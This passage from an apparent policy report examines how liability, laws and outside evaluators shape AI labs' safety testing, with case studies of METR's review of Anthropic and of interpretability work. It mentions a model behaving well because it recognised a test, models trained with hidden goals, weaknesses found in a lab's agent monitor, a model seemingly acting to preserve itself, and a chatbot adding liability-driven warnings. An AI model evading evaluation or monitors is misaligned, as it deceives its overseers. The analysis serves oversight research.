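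Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held in the later US sample, but the effect was much smaller. The same calculation gives 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for standard treatment. People may have become less impressed by AI, or differences between the two samples and questionnaires may have affected the ratings. Either way, the legal advantage of following AI advice looks less secure than it did in 2020.

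Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, but a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its results. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, which in one case was bleeding in the patient's brain.

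| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The figure in the third row is the false omission rate. If an AI tool clears 1,000 scans and ten of those patients have a bleed, the rate is 1%. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a human who also made a mistake.

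Taken at face value, the table's figures also imply that having AI worsens a radiologist's legal position once the AI detects more than roughly a quarter of the bleeds that the radiologist still misses. If the AI detects a share *p* of those bleeds, the radiologist's chance of losing is about 0.50 × (1 − *p*) + 0.75 × *p*, compared with 0.56 without AI. A tool that often gives correct warnings is therefore legally dangerous for a radiologist who often overrules it. However, the six-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, and good warnings should also reduce the number of bleeds that radiologists miss.

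A later experiment by members of the same team tested a possible defence, which was to read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The extra reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist still missed the bleed. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

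The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed already worked in this order. A breast radiologist who glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them would have been recorded as reading the image twice, just like a lung radiologist who examined every mark. If hospitals adopt double reading because it impresses jurors, no one will be able to tell from the records alone whether a radiologist examined the AI's marks or only glanced at them.

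Jurors who want to blame an AI system also have to decide what to do with that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 people divided fault among an AI system, the organisation that deployed it, its user and the victim. A third assigned some of the fault to the AI. When told that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, people often shifted that blame to the victim and the user.

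Jurors in these experiments favoured doctors who used a tool and agreed with it. They penalised doctors who overruled a correct warning, but judged them less harshly when there was a second reading or a published error rate. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly concludes from legal theory that following the machine looks like the safer choice. None of the experiments gave jurors a real trial with lawyers and competing experts, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The findings could still influence behaviour, because hospitals and insurers try to predict what a jury would do.

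### Writing down the reasons

None of these experiments tested whether recording why the AI was wrong helps a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recommends such records. It cites a report from September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. According to the review, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. A written reason would at least show that the doctor had considered the recommendation, and hospitals could use the records to find where a tool often fails.

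Doctors see a danger in such records too. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. The physicians were unsure how their usual ways of reducing legal risk would work with AI. Mansi and Riedl conclude that designers should tell physicians how medical notes and requests to audit the system might end up in a legal case. A doctor who reports a suspected software fault may help later patients but also create evidence that the doctor knew about it. Prediction 4, that people avoid or hide findings that create legal exposure, applies here to an individual doctor. The interviews show a motive for keeping quiet but no case of a doctor who did so.

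Explanations might help doctors here, though lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether doctors need them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents both sides. Some argue that doctors must justify their judgements and can't do so without knowing what a recommendation is based on. Others reply that evidence of a tool's accuracy is enough justification. The juror experiments offer some support to the second group, since an error rate helped the radiologist and no experiment tested an explanation.

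### A company's tests as evidence

Liability can change a product even when nobody sues. In a trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits, because a developer might have to pay for a harmful drug recommendation but not for an unnecessary test. They note that one stated aim of OpenAI's published guidelines is to protect the company from legal harm. But a developer with no fear of lawsuits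 might also warn people about antibiotics, because doctors often overprescribe them.

Liability's effect on what companies investigate is harder to observe. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and test results, in a process called discovery. If a company has found that its model fails for some users, a plaintiff can use that finding to show that the company could foresee the harm and to argue that it should have warned people. If the company did nothing about the finding, it may also justify punitive damages on top of compensation.

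Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. But many courts do not apply this rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so a company takes less legal risk by fixing a fault than by writing about it.

The most detailed recent allegations that a company limited research concern social media. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, US school districts accused Meta of ending a 2020 study, Project Mercury, because of its results. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

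In a separate case brought by the District of Columbia, a judge ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not keep certain communications with its lawyers secret. The judge found that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine discussions with its lawyers and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was liable for harming anyone.

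If the allegations are true, they are close to what prediction 4 describes. But Meta had employed the researchers and begun the work. A company may support research until it dislikes the results, and someone counting its research staff or planned studies would then find nothing unusual.

### Tests that lawyers commission

The outcome of the District of Columbia case depended on legal privilege, which in the United States is the right to keep communications made to obtain legal advice confidential. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that these communications include what employees tell the company's lawyers, but the underlying facts are not privileged. A related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company worried about what a test might show therefore has a reason to let its lawyers commission it.

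Hiring an investigator through a law firm does not always protect the investigator's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would probably have wanted such a report without any lawsuit. It had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant.

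A cautious lawyer has reason to keep tests separate from ordinary business and show the results to few people. Privilege is difficult to claim for a fairness test that engineers run before every release, and easier to claim for a single test that a law firm orders after a complaint. This gives companies a reason to test occasionally rather than routinely, and to keep the results from engineers who could fix the model. But without privilege, some companies might not run a risky test at all.

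The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act addresses part of this problem with a narrower privilege. A lender can keep the results of certain voluntary discrimination tests confidential, but only if it corrects any likely violations they reveal. The tests must also produce new information, so sending people to pose as borrowers can qualify but analysing existing loan files cannot. Many ordinary fairness tests of credit models rely on such files, so the privilege does little to protect the testing that models make easiest.

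### Duties that make ignorance expensive

A company that avoids testing can still be held liable. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US federal appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their field and must test their products. Under such a standard, a company can lose a lawsuit over dangers it should have known about.

Medicine has no such standard for AI yet. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that doctors' use of AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, argues that a tool's better average accuracy alone cannot oblige doctors to adopt it. It proposes that the duty depend on whether their institution has endorsed the tool and whether the tool meets minimum transparency standards.

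European law gives companies a reason to understand their automated decisions. Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

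The words "actually applied" resolve part of Rudin's objection that the EU's data protection law does not clearly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP does not calculate this, and the SHAP lists that Cheon and colleagues tested often included nothing that refused borrowers could usefully change. A company that follows the Court's suggestion will need a counterfactual explanation instead.

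Companies can no longer refuse to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling gives applicants a reviewer who can check an explanation against the model. But it covers only essentially automated decisions, takes effect only when somebody asks, and does not require the company to search for faults across all its customers.

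The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to disclose tests they have run, but not necessarily a reason to run them.

### When liability encourages a company to look

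US judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a test costs $0.1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault, which would cost $2 million to repair. The expected cost of testing and repairing is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = $0.5 million. If the fault would otherwise cause $5 million of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = $1 million, so a careful company runs the test. But if a company considers only its own costs, its decision depends on how much of that harm it will have to pay for.

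| Company's choice | Share of the harm it pays for | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 30% | 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = $0.3 million |
| Test and repair | none | $0.5 million |
| Test and leave the fault | 80%, because the finding is evidence | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = $0.9 million |

These invented numbers illustrate where prediction 4 should hold. If victims can prove only 30% of the harm without the test, the company prefers not to test. Once they can prove more than half, testing and repairing becomes the cheapest choice. If the repair costs only $0.5 million, the expected cost of testing and repairing falls to $0.2 million, and the company will test even if few victims can sue. The worst choice for the company is always to find the fault and leave it, so lawyers have most reason to discourage tests for problems that nobody intends to fix.

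Companies may also want tests for their own defence. The courts that Edelman and colleagues studied gave employers credit for having procedures, and a record of careful testing might persuade a jury in the same way. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, evidence that the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist, but the same error rate might harm the company that sold the AI. A hospital and its supplier can therefore want opposite results from the same test, and prediction 4 is more plausible for the supplier.

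The evidence for prediction 4 is still mostly indirect. The legal incentives are real, and the allegations against Meta and the missing audits in New York are consistent with them. But Meta disputes the allegations, and some New York employers published unfavourable results. Researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after a change in privilege or in the duty to test. They should expect the most avoidance where victims cannot tell that a system harmed them. A job applicant rejected by a faulty model may never suspect it, whereas a patient with an undiagnosed brain bleed eventually learns that something went wrong.

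## Whom AI labs answer to and what those reviewers ask for

Anyone harmed by an AI model can sue the lab that made it, but reviewers question the lab long before any lawsuit. The reviewers who can hurt a lab fastest, such as its investors and customers, mostly ask about its products and revenue. Reviewers who ask whether its models behave as intended usually have less power over the lab.

### Directors, staff, investors and customers

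Researchers at a lab answer to executives, who can hold back a model or pay for another test, and the executives answer to a board. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a launch. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect a majority of the directors. These reviewers can ask for any test result, usually in a private briefing, and can dismiss anyone whose answers they find unsatisfactory.

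That power can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days.

The episode also showed how much power staff have when they act together. Employees acting alone have less, though California now protects those who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Large labs there must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

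Investors can refuse to put in more money. Once a company offers shares to the public, investors can also sue over materially false statements in the offering documents. Anthropic has filed such documents, so it now has to describe its risks carefully to buyers of its shares as well as to safety researchers. Securities law requires it to disclose important risks but does not specify how to test a model.

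Business customers can switch to another supplier. A bank that rents a model will want to know about data security, reliability and price, and its validators may want test results too. The lab answers with contracts, certificates and technical documents. A customer can test the model on its own loan files, but cannot easily tell whether the model would behave differently if it detected no sign of being monitored.

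### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests.

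SB 53 defines some events that a lab must report, generally within 15 days. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A lab can report this only if its monitoring detects it. The lab's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but the lab decides how thoroughly to look for them. A lab could therefore do what prediction 4 describes and avoid tools whose findings create legal exposure.

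New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign dropped this ban and followed California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an office to oversee the labs in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

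The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

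The code comes closest to naming tools. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Its examples of newer safeguards include ways of making a model's written reasoning transparent. A developer may choose other methods if they are good enough.

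A signatory also has to set measurable risk tiers, decide which risks it will accept, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A knowledgeable reader might notice from these that the model misunderstood the task or that the grader marked a wrong answer as right, though five samples cannot prove that an evaluation was sound. Auditors in New York City's hiring market never had to supply similar evidence, which made it easier for poor audits to pass.

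| Rule | What the lab must produce | Tool or outcome named? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | No; the lab must follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Framework, model reports with samples, incident reports | Tools as examples; the lab sets the acceptable level of risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
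| White House Accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | No | The commitment is voluntary |

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, and since August 2026 it has also been able to examine a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If prediction 1 is right and labs choose tools to suit the reviewer who can impose consequences, European requests should influence them more than Californian ones.

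### Auditors before standards

President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

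Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the audits must cover. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring either a firm that checks whether the paperwork is complete or one that tries to get past the company's safeguards.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, had warned of this problem before the companies signed. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that people are talking about audits that the science can't yet support. Labs don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the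 benchmark. An auditor can still check whether a lab did what it promised, but that may not show whether the model is safe.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside evaluator has publicly reported doing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed whether AI is speeding up the company's work on its next models. Faster development leaves overseers less time to find a fault in one model before that model helps build another.

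METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

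Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the index used to rise by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. The new rate is about 1.9 times the old one.

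| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public cannot see, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

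METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but Brinsa reports that he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

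An earlier project gives that defence some support. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Except where noted in the report, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The heavy redactions came when METR studied how fast a lab was improving its models, which competitors would particularly like to know. But outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary, and the missing evidence is just as important if the motive for withholding it was commercial.

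Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have produced a figure for how much computing power the company used for safety, and such a figure is harder to fake than a policy document.

### The wording of the August risk report

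Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, and METR reviews parts of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

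The second report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that the company had failed to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had revealed so much that it did not have to. This openness is an exception to prediction 4, although nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

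In the public version of the report, Anthropic also said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Under the company's safety policy, a doubling is an early warning. Brinsa compares this wording with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

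In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

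This was a disagreement about wording, and neither number is precise enough to settle it. But a company that sets its own numerical threshold has a reason to describe a borderline result as below it. The public version also left out the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

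On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have contributed, but so may newer data or the legal duty to be accurate with investors.

### A supervisor that can be sent home

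In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The company has since given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

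Bank supervisors test for effective challenge by looking at a reviewer's incentives, skill and standing, and METR has the skill. It also has its own funding, with about $71 million in new commitments by August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But it depends on labs for access, and has noted that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

METR has the weakest standing of the three because it cannot order a lab to delay a model or hand over data. It can find faults, but the lab chooses whether to fix them. In one three-week exercise, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the working system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

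METR can also give other people grounds to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. A subpoena would let Congress insist on an answer.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Outside reviewers could compare labs more easily if every lab reported the same number. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

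A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

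Perplexity depends on how the software divides up the text. If another model splits the same passage into eight tokens and gives it the same overall probability, its perplexity is 256^(1/8) = 2, although it predicts the passage no better. A rule could avoid this by measuring uncertainty per character. Choosing which text to test on is harder. OpenAI's published record used its internal code, which outsiders cannot test models on. If the labs shared a standard text, somebody could train a model on it.

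Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It can become much better at writing software this way without becoming better at predicting text.

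Kaplan's last objection follows the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model. A limit on perplexity would constrain a lab's progress in text prediction but not its progress through reinforcement learning. The lab would have a reason to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, and its models could keep becoming more capable while their official perplexity stayed the same. A limit on several measures would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to decide how to weigh them.

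The proposal fits prediction 2, that distrusted organisations prefer a repeatable number to expert judgement, because rival labs have little reason to trust each other's claims. Kaplan's reply shows that this preference has limits, since Anthropic faces similar scrutiny and still objected to the simplest number proposed. Both labs also have a commercial interest in the choice, because a limit on perplexity would most restrict a lab that gets more of its progress from text prediction.

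With an agreed perplexity limit, a reviewer could determine when a lab has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Experts would still have to make the most difficult judgement, which is whether those safeguards are adequate.

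## Which alignment tools AI labs use, and whether the predictions hold

A lab deciding whether to release a model can check it in several ways. A capability test measures what the model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. A behaviour test puts the model in a realistic situation and records what it does, for example whether it tries to disable the software that monitors it. Probes and chain-of-thought monitoring can also run while people use the model. The most ambitious method is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out in detail how the model's internal calculations produce its answers.

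### What the predictions imply for labs

If labs choose tools to suit the reviewers who can impose consequences (prediction 1), they should put most of their effort into testing capabilities and preventing misuse. Governments worry about hackers and weapons, and the EU asks for evaluations in its code of practice. No powerful reviewer demands a complete account of a model's inner workings, so labs should rarely reverse-engineer their models.

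Prediction 2, that organisations prefer standard output to expert judgement, also favours capability tests, which produce scores, and probes, which score every request. Reverse-engineering should be adopted less because only experts can judge the result. Chain-of-thought monitoring falls in between, since somebody has to interpret the reasoning, but a second model can read it and raise an alarm.

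Prediction 3 is that labs will adopt tools in name only where reviewers can't check the substance. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a capability test, but they can't easily check a claim that the model has no hidden aims. Capability results should therefore change releases more often than alignment results do. Prediction 4 is that labs will avoid or hide findings that create legal exposure. If so, they would be reluctant to publish their own monitoring failures or to train models to misbehave in order to study them.

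The rival view, prediction 5, is that tools spread if they are useful and take few resources, regardless of what reviewers ask for. On this view, probes and chain-of-thought monitoring should spread because they take few resources, and capability tests should spread because they show developers whether a model is improving. Predictions 2 and 5 both imply that probes will be popular and reverse-engineering will decline, so that pattern could not show which prediction is right.

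### A forecast from 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used similar reasoning to make their own forecasts. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. They then asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

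| Research area | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | No large decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large decline |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large decline |
| Models trained to misbehave for study | 1 | Little growth |
| Control (limiting harm from a model with the wrong aims) | 0 | Some growth |

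The other ten papers covered smaller areas such as honesty and power-seeking.

Human feedback fits prediction 5 well, because training on people's preferences makes a chatbot much more helpful. Interpretability fits none of the predictions. It was the second-largest area, although Delaney and colleagues thought that most customers would hardly notice it, its commercial benefits were indirect, and companies might fear it because progress could encourage governments to demand explanations. They suggest that it helps with hiring, or that it reflects the values and history of Anthropic, which produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers counted in that passage (they give a total of 19 elsewhere). The three labs had similar regulators and customers, so pressure from outside reviewers is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

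These counts measure what labs publish, not which tools they use. A lab may rely on a tool without writing a paper about it, and Delaney and colleagues note that work on robustness is especially likely to stay private because it could help attackers. They also relied on their own judgment of the incentives, and others might have judged them differently.

The forecast about control looks right. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models.

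The forecast about models trained to misbehave has held up less well. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid this research, partly because of the legal risk behind prediction 4. But Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic later taught a model a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it, and most did. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were recommending the same kind of exercise to test their methods. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

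Research that was expected to be a legal liability had become part of a company's case to its reviewers. This is only moderate evidence against prediction 4. Findings about a model that researchers deliberately made faulty do less legal damage than a fault in a model on sale. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledged that Anthropic, which pioneered the research, might continue it against its own incentives. Nobody appears to have repeated their count, so it is unclear how much of this research other labs now do.

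### Why Google DeepMind gave up on complete explanations

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a nearly complete understanding of a model. It now looks for smaller problems on which it can measure success. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, explained why in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written statement, mentions disappointment with the limited progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most existing techniques also work poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and inventing a new method only after these have failed.

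Nanda's team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activations into many separate concepts. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve a score for how well the concepts could reconstruct those activations. Nanda learned little from this, because nobody knew whether a better score made the technique more useful. When the team turned to practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but probes and other simple methods were better at detecting concepts the researchers already had in mind.

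This complicates prediction 2. The researchers had pursued a number that was easy to improve and hard to interpret, and nothing in Nanda's account suggests that an outside reviewer wanted it. People also like numbers because they need to know whether their own work is making progress.

Nanda's favourite example of a simple method comes from Anthropic. In its tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly, but the model was recognising that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference from the activations during the tests:

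new activations = old activations − c × (activations when "tested" − activations with "real user"),

where c sets the strength of the change. Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, and that the two prompts produced (3, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0). If the activations during a test were (2.5, 4), subtracting the difference once would change them to (0.5, 4). The first number, which carries the information about being tested, falls sharply, and the other stays the same.

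According to Nanda, this seems to have stopped the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so Anthropic could go back to measuring its behaviour. The years of work on complete explanations contributed almost nothing to this fix. Repairing a behaviour test is a useful role for an interpretability tool, even if no regulator ever hears about it.

Most of Nanda's reasons for the change are technical, but one is the need to convince other people. If a model put a serious security hole into monitoring code, Nanda thinks people would not respond properly unless researchers could show what had happened, why, and whether it mattered. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described an investigation of this kind into a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. The team concluded that the model was just confused. Detailed investigation therefore still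 has a place at Google DeepMind, partly because researchers have to convince decision-makers.

### Probes in use

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that monitoring has to be cheap. If a monitor doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main AI model, Google would have to double its budget for running the model. Probes avoid this problem because they read activations the model has already calculated.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation. On a fixed set of attempts to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, the probes were about as robust as classifiers built from separate language models.

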